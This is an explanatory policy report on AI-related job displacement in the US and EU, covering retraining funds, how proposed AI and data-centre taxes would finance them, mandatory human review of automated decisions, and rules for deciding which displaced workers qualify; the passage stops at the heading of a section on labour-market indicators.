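# Public retraining funds and mandatory human review of automated decisions

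## What retraining funds and human review are meant to do

Retraining funds and human review are two of the main tools governments have for helping people hurt by automation. A retraining fund is meant to help people who lose their work. It is public money that a law sets aside to pay for training, and often for living costs, while workers move to new jobs. Mandatory human review is meant to correct mistaken or unfair treatment. The law requires organisations that use software to judge people to have somebody check the result, and that person must have the power to change it.

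### The claims clerk

A clerk has handled household claims at an insurance company for eleven years. She reads the form, looks at the photographs, checks the policy and proposes a payment. Then the company installs an AI system that does all of this for simple claims, and within a year the company cuts twelve of the twenty jobs on her team, including hers.

Her case is ordinary for late 2026. US insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The trade publication Human Resources Director reported that Allstate, a large American insurer, cited AI as a factor in its own cuts (*AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). By then, employment at US insurers had fallen for thirteen months in a row (Sellers, *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs*, 2026).

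The clerk is a displaced worker, meaning someone who has lost a job because the employer cut or automated the work, and not through personal fault. A colleague whom the insurer dismissed for faking expenses is not a displaced worker. A machinist whose factory closed for lack of orders is one, even though software played no part, so a law meant to help only people displaced by AI has to add a test of cause. That test is hard to apply. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs themselves. In the clerk's office, the system took over only the simple claims, and the insurer chose to use the saved hours to cut posts rather than speed up service. After a bad year, it might have cut some of the twelve posts anyway.

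If she qualifies, the fund can pay for a course in a field such as bookkeeping or medical coding, and perhaps part of her rent while she attends. This is a big help to someone who has a mortgage and skills that fit one industry. But the fund has no authority over the insurer's decisions. Its administrators cannot review whether the AI system handles claims well, whether the company picked the right twelve people, or whether it should have cut anyone. A certificate also doesn't guarantee her a job.

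### The rejected applicant

The applicant wants a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer's software compares his application with the records of past hires and gives him 41 points out of 100. The employer has set the cut-off at 60, and a rejection arrives by email that night. Much of the shortfall comes from a two-year gap in his work history, when he was caring for his mother. He explained this in his cover letter, but the software scores only dates and job titles.

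He has received an automated decision, which is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes through a score, a ranking or a recommendation. It is also an adverse decision, one that goes against the person, such as a dismissal, a refusal of credit or a loss of benefit. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. It may have bought the software from another company and have little idea how it produces the score.

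In his case the system made the decision, and nobody at the company read the application. This is a solely automated decision, one in which no person had a meaningful part. Many systems only recommend. A recruiter might instead receive a list of 300 applicants ranked by score and be free to invite any of them. The recruiter formally makes every choice, but with only an afternoon to spare will probably read just the top twenty applications. An applicant ranked 190th then gets the same email as before without anyone having considered him. The line between deciding and recommending therefore depends on how people use the output as well as on what the software produces, and much of the law on review depends on where a legislature or court draws it.

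A human reviewer who reads the applicant's cover letter can see that the gap has an innocent explanation and put him back among the candidates. To do this, the reviewer needs the relevant information, enough time, some competence in the matter and the authority to change the outcome. Review that meets these conditions is called meaningful human review. Someone who can see only the number 41 and a "confirm" button meets none of them. Even well-equipped reviewers tend to go along with what a system proposes, which psychologists call automation bias.

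The timing of human review matters a great deal. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, an overview of American legislation, found that lawmakers differ on whether human review happens by default or only on request, and on whether the reviewer makes the initial decision or enters only on appeal. Washington State chose early review for health insurance. Under a 2026 law, a physician must review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit, and the patient does not have to request it. When review happens only on request, a job applicant has to learn that software rejected him, know that he can object, and object in time. By then the employer may have filled the post.

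Deployers prefer the later point because it takes less staff time. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the software rejects 900 of them. At five minutes a case, checking every rejection before it goes out takes 75 hours. If 2% of those rejected ask for a review afterwards, the employer has 18 cases to check, which takes an hour and a half. However, reviewing only on request misses everyone who did not know to ask, and checking every rejection gives the employer a strong reason to cut the time per case from five minutes to thirty seconds.

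Review can change who gets a job and make the process fairer to all 1,000 people, but even a very good review does not create more jobs. If the warehouse needs one supervisor, it will hire one, whatever the reviewer finds. This limit is looser for a loan or a welfare benefit, since approving one person need not mean refusing another.

The same person may need both retraining and human review. If the insurer used performance scores to choose which twelve posts to cut, the clerk may want to contest that decision, but the fund can only help her with the course. When she finishes the course and applies for bookkeeping jobs, she may well be screened by the same kind of software that rejected the applicant.

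### How many jobs AI has displaced

There is no reliable count of jobs lost to AI. The best-known tally of announced US job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Human Resources Director reports that, by the firm's count, employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total, and for 142,393 since January, roughly 21%. The October figure was only 1,265, so a few large announcements can probably swing the series. The firm records employers' stated reasons without verifying them, and some announced cuts never take place. Employers can also blame AI for cuts that weak sales would have forced anyway, and the tally leaves out jobs that disappear when employers quietly automate work and leave vacancies unfilled.

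The wider labour market shows no collapse. According to Blumenfeld's figures, announced job cuts of all kinds were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Blake's *List of companies laying off employees in December* (2026). That month, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quoted Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, on the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

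But averages can hide a lot, so economists also compare occupations. They rate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or already does, and check whether exposed occupations have fared worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) did this with records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Its November 2025 version reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

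Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute the cause. They point out that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, could plausibly have had any effect. They argue that employers had already stopped hiring, and that employment later fell because employers did not replace the people who left. The timing fits rising interest rates better than AI, an argument that Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* sets out in its review of the dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks to individual firms, which addresses the simplest form of the objection but does not rule out a hiring freeze that fell harder on exposed occupations within each firm.

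Newer data have not settled the matter. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June to August 2026 because this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without a degree. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched unemployment insurance claims to the AI exposure of each claimant's occupation. They found no statewide surge through May 2026, but claims from exposed workers had risen since 2022 among the college-educated and in the San Francisco Bay Area, and were particularly high in technology sectors. AI could therefore have a sharp effect on particular groups and only a small one on the state as a whole.

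The most useful findings for a retraining fund are about how people end up without work. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations, but workers there are not losing their jobs any faster. They are taking longer to find new ones, as Kaymak showed in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. AI can be only part of the reason. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso calculated that less-exposed workers account for roughly half of the overall fall in job-finding since mid-2023. Economists at the Dallas Fed instead traced the problem to young people who would once have moved straight into a job from outside the workforce and now do not. They and Kaymak agree that layoffs are not the main cause.

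If that is right, the standard picture of a displaced worker fits only some of the people whom AI may be hurting. A graduate who was never hired has no layoff to prove, so a fund that requires such proof will turn that graduate away. The clerk can prove she was laid off, but finding her next job will probably be harder, and the fund helps with that only if the course leads to work that employers are hiring for.

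The uncertainty also affects how much to spend. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from an AI policy research organisation, warns that overreacting could misallocate resources and underpreparing could leave workers without support. It also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, which several bills now before Congress assume in some form. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth published in November 2026, argues more firmly that uncertainty about the pace is no excuse for failing to help workers today. This seems right for help that is available whatever the cause of a layoff, but less persuasive for a large new scheme that pays out only on proof that AI was the cause.

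### Compliance on paper

A government can set up a retraining fund or require human review, and everyone involved can follow the rules, without much changing for the people these policies are meant to help. A fund can pay for a clerk's course and the college can record that she completed it, but a year later she may still be looking for work or have taken a job she could have had without the certificate. An employer can have someone glance at an applicant's score and click, and the file will show a human review. Khan describes bills under which any human review, however brief, frees a business from having to disclose that it used AI, and notes that some researchers dismiss the human check as "procedural theater".

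Both tools should therefore be judged by whether compliance makes a difference to the person affected. The fund should leave the clerk in better work than she would have found without it, and the review should give the applicant a real chance of a different answer.

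## Raising the money for a retraining fund

Retraining is expensive mainly because people need an income while they study. Suppose the claims clerk's bookkeeping course costs $6,000 and lasts 26 weeks, and the fund pays her $450 a week. Those payments come to $11,700, almost twice the tuition, and bring the total to $17,700. At that rate, $50 million covers about 2,800 people. If the fund pays only tuition, the same money covers about 8,300, but many displaced workers cannot go half a year without pay and will not enrol. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of running the scheme. If administration takes a tenth of the budget, the 2,800 falls to about 2,500.

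A government can raise the money from general taxation, employers, AI companies or the owners of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The choice determines who bears the cost. Ideally, revenue would rise as more workers were displaced, and companies would find the charge hard to avoid. No source in use or under discussion meets both criteria well.

### General appropriations

The simplest method is for a legislature to appropriate money from general tax revenue. All taxpayers contribute, nobody has to define AI, and a company cannot escape the cost by relabelling its products. But the amount does not change with AI adoption unless legislators vote to change it, and retraining has to compete for funding every year with schools, roads and hospitals.

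The North Carolina General Assembly's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI Act* (2026), or S988, is a small example. The bill would move $50 million into a new AI Workforce Transition Fund from the state's Opportunity Scholarships, which help families pay for private schools. The money would be what the scholarship programme had left unspent at the end of the 2025–26 budget year. It would otherwise carry over into the next year's scholarships, so the programme would bear the cost. The bill covers training and credentials and does not mention living costs, so at $6,000 a course the money might reach the full 8,300 people. But the transfer would happen only once, and spread over five years it would pay for fewer than 1,700 people a year.

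About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of options from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, the general revenue available for a large national fund will weaken just as more workers ask for help. The federal government can borrow through such a period, but most states have to balance their budgets.

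Legislators can also give a retraining fund too little money. *AI for America*, a September 2025 policy roadmap from the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, says this happened to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

One option is to repair the general tax system. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that politicians are arguing about which AI tax to adopt before deciding what it is for. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Gordon and Patel would rather change how the country taxes capital as a whole, because the gains from AI will probably go mostly to owners of capital, who already pay lower tax rates than workers. This would protect tax revenue without requiring a definition of AI, but it would not reserve any of that revenue for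 displaced workers.

### Payroll levies

A levy is a tax or charge whose proceeds the law reserves for a stated purpose. Singapore and France both pay for training with levies on wages. Singapore's Skills Development Levy charges employers 0.25% of the first S$4,500 of each employee's monthly pay, or at most S$11.25 a month per employee. France charges employers 1% of payroll, or 0.55% if they have fewer than eleven employees. The French levy funds apprenticeships and individual training accounts, which workers can spend on courses from approved providers.

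Employers pay a payroll levy, though economists generally expect them to recover much of it by raising wages more slowly. The levy is cheap to collect because employers already report wages to the authorities. Even a low rate raises a large sum because it applies to nearly every job. At Singapore's rate of 0.25 percent, each trillion dollars of wages yields $2.5 billion, enough to support about 141,000 people at $17,700 each.

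The weakness of a payroll levy is that it raises less when software replaces staff. Suppose the clerk's insurer is in Singapore and pays everyone on her team more than S$4,500 a month. When it cuts twelve of the team's twenty jobs, including hers, its levy for the team drops from S$225 a month to S$90. The insurer now contributes less to her retraining, and employers who kept their staff have to make up the difference. A company can save the same amount by replacing employees with contractors. At these rates nobody would automate a job just to escape the levy, but a levy high enough to pay for mass retraining would add to the cost of employing people.

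Ramzanali's catalogue includes a layoff tax and a displaced worker surcharge, both of which would fall on the employer responsible. Employers could avoid either charge by leaving posts empty when people quit. If Kaymak is right that the problem is slow hiring rather than layoffs, a charge on layoffs would miss much of it. And if the charge applied only to layoffs caused by AI, employers who now blame AI for their cuts would quickly start blaming weak sales.

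### Taxes on AI revenue

Several members of Congress want AI companies to pay. An ordinary tax on profits would not achieve this yet because, as Ramzanali notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on revenue brings in money from the first sale and raises more as customers buy more AI.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a tax of this kind early in 2026. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* describes it as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on the revenue of AI companies. An excise tax is a tax on a particular product or activity. "Progressive" means the rate rises with revenue, and "non-deductible" means a company could not subtract the tax from its profits when calculating its income tax. The money would pay for retraining, a living stipend and health benefits, so each worker would probably cost more than $17,700. Axios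 reported no rate, so it is impossible to estimate how many workers the tax could support.

Kelly's bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would set up an AI Horizon Fund and pay for it with three taxes. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) lists them as taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Some of the most profitable companies in the world already earn advertising revenue, so taxing it could give the fund a dependable income, but that revenue has little to do with whether AI is displacing workers. The excess-profits tax could raise a lot if AI companies become very profitable, but it would raise nothing from a company that makes a loss.

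Because tax revenue would take time to build up, Kelly would start the fund with a $30 billion appropriation, which the fund would repay to the Treasury. That could support about 1.7 million people at $17,700 each, but the bill would also spend the money on higher unemployment benefits and small-business programmes. Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much the taxes would raise a year and got no immediate answer. Without an estimate, nobody can judge how soon the fund could repay the Treasury or how much would then be left for workers.

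The main objection to taxing revenue is that it ignores costs. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a critique by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson for the centre-right Tax Foundation, shows how a 4% tax on revenue can take 40% or 200% of a company's profit. A company with $100 of revenue and $90 of costs makes a $10 profit, and the $4 tax takes 40% of it. If its costs are $98, the profit is $2 and the tax is twice that. A company losing money would also pay the tax.

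Representative Greg Casar of Texas sees this as an advantage. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), he argues that employers may fire workers long before AI companies show a profit, and that the money has to be available when the firings happen. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and that he called it a reasonable solution even though it was against his financial interest.

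A more practical worry is that companies could avoid a tax on AI sales. A software company that bundles an AI assistant with its office programs at a single price can claim that very little of that price is for AI. An insurer that builds its own AI claims system sells no AI, so it would owe nothing.

### Taxes on tokens and computation

Another approach is to tax AI use. AI companies measure use in tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, and already charge many customers by the token. Under Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a large AI company would pay 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was higher.

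Charging the larger of the two amounts limits how much a company can save by bundling AI with other products. Suppose a company earns $10 billion from AI services and processes tokens worth $12 billion, some of which it gives away inside other products. It would owe $300 million based on revenue and $240 million based on tokens, so it pays $300 million. If it cuts its AI revenue to $6 billion by charging more for other software, the revenue-based amount falls to $180 million, but it still owes $240 million for the tokens. It therefore saves $60 million instead of $120 million. Somebody would have to decide what tokens are worth when nobody sells them separately, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue for a low figure.

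Casar's bill also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer that replaced its clerks with a downloaded model would therefore owe the tax. But the tax depends on the insurer's reasons for using the model, and the insurer could say that it wanted to settle claims faster.

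The tax rates would rise with unemployment. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, gives 2% and 3% as the rates when unemployment is at or below 5%, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work. Of all the federal proposals, this one links the money raised most directly to the number of people without jobs. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions. AI companies would then pay more to deal with job losses they had not caused, at a time when their customers were cutting back.

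Casar's plan would put most of the money into creating public jobs and at most 20% a year into training. A 3% tax raises $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, and a fifth of that would support about 34,000 people at $17,700 each.

Opponents say taxing AI use would slow the economy. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ostertag (2026) argues that a tax on computing power would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little to protect workers. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota warns that development would move to other countries, including China. Casar replies that slower adoption would give workers time to adapt, and says he does not want a race to the bottom with China.

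Both sides probably exaggerate what a tax of 2% or 3% would do. If an employer can replace a $60,000 clerk with $5,000 of AI services, a 3% tax raises the price of those services to $5,150, and the employer will still replace the clerk. A tax this low would save few jobs and seems unlikely to drive much investment abroad. It would mainly raise money. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job losses prove wrong. But it could still raise a lot, since people may use a great deal of AI without losing their jobs, and the tax would fall on a tool that helps nurses as well as on one that replaces clerks.

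Kelly's tax on AI use has a different problem, which is how it measures use. Leahey (2026), who writes for Bloomberg Tax, points out that the bill taxes computational processing but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Data size is a poor measure of computing work. A model might spend an hour on a difficult insurance claim and produce one paragraph, well under 10 kilobytes, while a two-megabyte picture generated in a few seconds comes to 200 units. If the tax counts only the model's final output, it will fall heavily on images and video and lightly on much of the office work that AI is most likely to take over.

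In Kelly's favour, file sizes are easy to audit, and a kilobyte is the same at every company. Tokens vary between companies because each developer decides how its models divide up text, and a developer could redesign its models to use fewer tokens for the same work. That is why Casar originally proposed measuring computing power as well as tokens.

Electricity is even easier to measure. In August 2026, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a bill to charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports that the charge is projected to raise $1.76 billion a year, which Salinas would spend on things like affordable housing and public lands. The same sum could retrain about 99,000 people a year at $17,700 each. But the charge would raise less as chips became more efficient, and American companies could still use AI running in data centres abroad.

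### Withdrawing tax breaks

A government can also raise money by ending a tax break that AI companies receive. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed ending one such break, accelerated depreciation, in the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

When a business buys equipment, it can deduct the cost from its taxable income, normally over several years. Accelerated depreciation lets it deduct more of the cost early, and the most generous version, bonus depreciation, currently lets it deduct everything in the first year. If a profitable company taxed at 21% buys $100 million of servers, bonus depreciation saves it $21 million in tax in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $4.2 million a year. The total saving is the same, but with the slower schedule the Treasury would have an extra $16.8 million in the first year and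 would give it back over the next four.

Warner's bill would deny bonus depreciation for new property in AI data centres. Each year, the Treasury would calculate the extra revenue this had raised over the previous twelve months and transfer that amount to a National Workforce Transition Fund. The fund could pay for training accounts and grants to employers, among other things, and workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. Both the transfers and the denial of the tax break would end after five years.

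The cost would fall mainly on profitable owners of data centres. A company making a loss has no income tax to reduce, so losing an early deduction would cost it little at first. Revenue would rise and fall with construction, which suits a period in which companies build data centres and cut jobs at the same time. If most of the job losses came after the building boom, however, the fund would be short of money or already closed.

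An estimate for another Warner bill gives a rough guide to the amount. Lautz and colleagues modelled the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of July 2026, which also denies bonus depreciation but exempts buildings with a high environmental rating. They estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, with a range of roughly $17 billion to $47 billion depending mostly on how many data centres it covers. Annual revenue would start at $6.9 billion, drop to $1.9 billion in 2032 and turn negative in 2034. Nearly all the ten-year total would arrive in the first five years, because the change mostly brings forward tax that companies would have paid later.

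If the Fund Act raised similar sums, the fund would receive around $6 billion a year, enough to support about 340,000 people at $17,700 each if it spent the money on nothing else. The government would in effect be borrowing from its own future revenue, and future taxpayers would cover the gap when that revenue fell short. This is a sensible way to pay for a temporary surge in retraining, but it cannot support a permanent programme.

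The bill's timetable needs work. Each transfer depends on revenue from the previous twelve months, so the fund would have almost nothing in its first year. Yet the bill requires the fund to pay for a $3 million study, with an initial report due within 90 days. The authority to spend the money also ends on the same day as the transfers, which would leave hardly any time to use a payment made near the end.

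Even with money in the fund, officials could spend it only "to the extent provided for by appropriation Acts". Congress would have to vote for the spending and could leave the money unspent. Kelly's 2025 roadmap calls for a trust fund outside the annual appropriations process, which would avoid this.

Companies would look for ways around the definition of an AI data centre, which covers any site that has at least one graphics processing unit and uses at least 20% of its capacity for AI. Lautz and colleagues point out that the similar definition in Warner's other bill gives no method for measuring the 20%. An owner might measure floor space, electricity or computing time, whichever gives the lowest figure. The Fund Act also defines a graphics processing unit partly by its ability to speed up image rendering, so the owner of a centre with only chips designed purely for AI might claim that the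 rule does not apply.

Lautz and colleagues also object that denying the tax break would complicate the tax code and could push investment overseas. In their own model, the long-run damage to the US economy is less than 0.05%. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, opposes blocking data centres but thinks demand for them is strong enough for companies to build them without subsidies. If so, ending a subsidy would deter little investment.

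Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would go further than Warner. In August 2026 he published a white paper that proposed ending several tax breaks and introducing a tax on the receipts of data centre operators, with priority for people harmed by AI in spending the money. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* that bills followed in October. The receipts tax would continue to raise money after the gain from slower depreciation had faded, but it shares the weakness of other taxes on revenue in that it ignores profit.

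### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the yield follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina S988 | The state scholarship programme | Nothing, as it is a single transfer | Went to the state Senate's rules committee on May 4, 2026 |
| Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Owners of AI data centres | Investment in data centres | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 |
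| Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Large AI companies and some users of open-weight models | AI sales and use, at rates that rise with unemployment | Introduced on August 6, 2026; now with two House committees |
| Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act | The largest technology companies | Advertising revenue, AI output and excess profits | Introduced on September 24, 2026, with no co-sponsors |
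| Schatz's excise tax | AI companies | AI revenue | Planned in February 2026; apparently not introduced |
| Wyden's data centre bills | Data centre owners and operators | Investment and receipts | Put forward in October 2026 |

Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals by early December 2026. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, including Warner's other data centre bill and the Salinas electricity tax. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Warner could provide money for the fund's first year and Kelly could replace the 10-kilobyte unit. S988 is a state bill, so the federal deadline does not affect it, but its effective date was July 1, 2026, and it relies on money left over from a budget year that has closed.

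## Deciding which workers qualify

A retraining fund needs a rule for choosing whom to help. It can require proof that workers lost their jobs because of a specified cause, such as foreign trade or AI. Officials can instead use labour-market data to identify struggling occupations, industries or regions and help the workers in them. Or a government can give every adult some money for training, whether or not they have lost a job. Stricter rules reduce spending on people who would have found work anyway, but they also exclude more people who need help.

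### Proving the cause

The United States required proof of cause in Trade Adjustment Assistance. A worker who had lost a job to foreign trade could not simply apply. The Department of Labor first had to certify that trade had contributed to the layoff. The procedure appears in GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress:

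1. At least three workers, their union, their employer or a workforce agency filed a petition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it had to identify the petitioners, the firm and the place where the group worked.
2. The department checked that the firm had laid off, or was about to lay off, a significant proportion of its workers.
3. Investigators looked for a link to trade. They asked the employer about the layoff, asked its customers whether they had switched to imports, and examined figures for the industry.
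4. The department had 40 days to certify or deny the petition. A group that lost could ask it to reconsider or go to the US Court of International Trade.
5. The state contacted the workers, who then applied individually. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, a certification generally covered layoffs from one year before the petition to two years after the decision.

Workers could qualify if imports or a move abroad had "contributed importantly" to the layoff, even if trade was not the only cause. Workers at a supplier could also qualify, for instance if a certified firm had bought at least 20% of the supplier's output.

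From 2004 to 2006, the department certified 66% of the 7,100 petitions it investigated and took 32 days on average. Workers appealed 16% of the refusals and won about a third of those appeals, so some groups that never appealed would presumably have won too. By comparison, the department refused about 60% of petitions in 1980 and 85% in 1981, according to GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982).

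The most common reason for refusal in 2006 was that the workers did not produce an "article", which meant a physical product. This reason accounted for 44% of the 800 denials, and it applied whether or not trade had caused the job losses. A claims clerk whose job had moved to India would have been refused on that ground.

Congress opened Trade Adjustment Assistance to service workers in 2009, during a recession, and petitions surged. GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2012) found that decisions took 153 days on average in the quarter after the change took effect. The Labor Department hired staff and reduced the delay, but five months is a long time for workers to wait to learn whether they can afford a course. A wave of AI layoffs could easily produce the same backlog.

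The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes how the programme then shrank in two stages. In July 2021, new groups of service workers became ineligible again, as did most workers whose jobs had moved to countries without a US free trade agreement. On July 1, 2022, the department lost its authority to certify anyone new. The House of Representatives had passed two bills that would have extended the programme, but neither extension became law.

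When the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance programme closed, people already receiving benefits kept them. Workers in certified groups who still had their jobs then got no benefits when they lost them later. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports that these included about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the department had no power to carry out. All but 28 of the petitions had arrived after the programme closed. The department's website says it may not accept new petitions, but also gives two fax numbers for sending them.

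### Counting redundancies

The European Union no longer requires proof of why workers lost their jobs. It created the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for workers displaced by changes in world trade, and extended it in 2009 to those who lost work in the financial crisis. Since 2021 the fund has covered any large restructuring, whatever the reason. Eligibility now depends on the number of jobs lost, normally at least 200, and a national government has to apply on the workers' behalf.

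In May 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026) opened the fund to workers whose employer plans to cut their jobs. The threshold is again 200 workers, within one company and one country. The employer asks the government to apply and pays the national share of the cost. The fund can pay for training and guidance but not for allowances, since these workers still draw wages. Workers at the company's suppliers can join if the company agrees and their jobs are clearly threatened by its restructuring.

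Lawmakers worried that companies planning job cuts would use up the budget. Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves agreement reached with EU Council on new amendments* reports that at least 40% of the annual maximum is reserved for people who have already lost their work. Claims for planned redundancies cannot exceed €4 million each, and applications are due within 14 weeks after the company notifies the authorities. The fund's current rules expire at the end of 2027.

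Counting redundancies is much easier than establishing their cause, but a threshold makes one worker's help depend on how many colleagues lose their jobs at the same time. The claims clerk was one of twelve people made redundant, so she would get nothing. If the job losses seriously harm the economy, the regulation allows smaller cases in small labour markets and, exceptionally, elsewhere. Even so, the fund is poorly suited to helping workers affected by AI if companies cut a few posts at a time or just stop hiring.

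### Asking employers whether AI was the cause

Customs records show imports, and investigators can find out whether a factory has moved abroad. But when an insurer gives a clerk's work to software, most of the evidence is inside the company. A fund that required proof of automation would depend heavily on what employers were willing to admit.

New York has tried asking employers whether automation contributed to their layoffs. Before a mass layoff, larger employers must file a notice under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act or a state version of it. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that New York's version applies to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed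 to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology.

More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none ticked the box, according to The National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that they included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools.

Employers elsewhere were more willing to cite AI as a reason for layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,694 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. This does not show that anyone in New York filed a false form, because the two counts cover different companies and some of the layoffs may have had nothing to do with AI. But a company may have good reasons to tell investors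 one thing and the government another. Investors may see AI as a sign of efficiency, while ticking a box on a government form could attract regulators, unions and reporters.

Even an honest employer may not know how many of its job cuts AI caused. Suppose the clerk's insurer was also losing customers. Weak sales alone would have led it to cut eight posts and AI alone would have led it to cut ten, but with both it cut twelve. The insurer could correctly calculate AI's share in two ways, which answer slightly different questions. If it takes the weak sales as given, AI added four cuts, or 33% of the total. If it counts the cuts AI would have led to by itself, the figure is ten, or 83%.

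Two federal proposals would require employers to make this kind of judgement. According to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a Senate bill led by Jim Banks of Indiana, would make them report when AI was "a substantial factor" in a mass layoff. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, uses the same test and would also require employers to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it, and list anything they had done to retrain staff. A good-faith estimate would be enough. The Department of Labor would have 300 days to explain how to make one, and in doing so would have to choose between calculations like the 33% and the 83%.

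The draft also sets aside $1 million to study a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program modelled partly on the trade programme. The study's questions, which the sponsors evidently consider unresolved, include how to decide quickly and reliably who qualifies, what evidence to require, and whether to give preliminary approval while an investigation continues.

Giella counts three states with disclosure rules. California's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers mass layoffs caused by AI or other automated technology. The law firm Littler's summary, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, notes that the penalties and coverage thresholds stay the same. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) expresses doubt that employers will admit that automation caused their layoffs.

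New York's legislature has approved a bill requiring companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports could reveal hiring freezes, which layoff notices don't show. In late August, the sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

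Disclosure is useful for research, but basing benefits on it would be risky. Many employers would tick the disclosure box out of kindness if doing so gave each departing worker $17,700 at no cost to the employer, but hardly any would if it also triggered a tax.

### Using labour-market indicators

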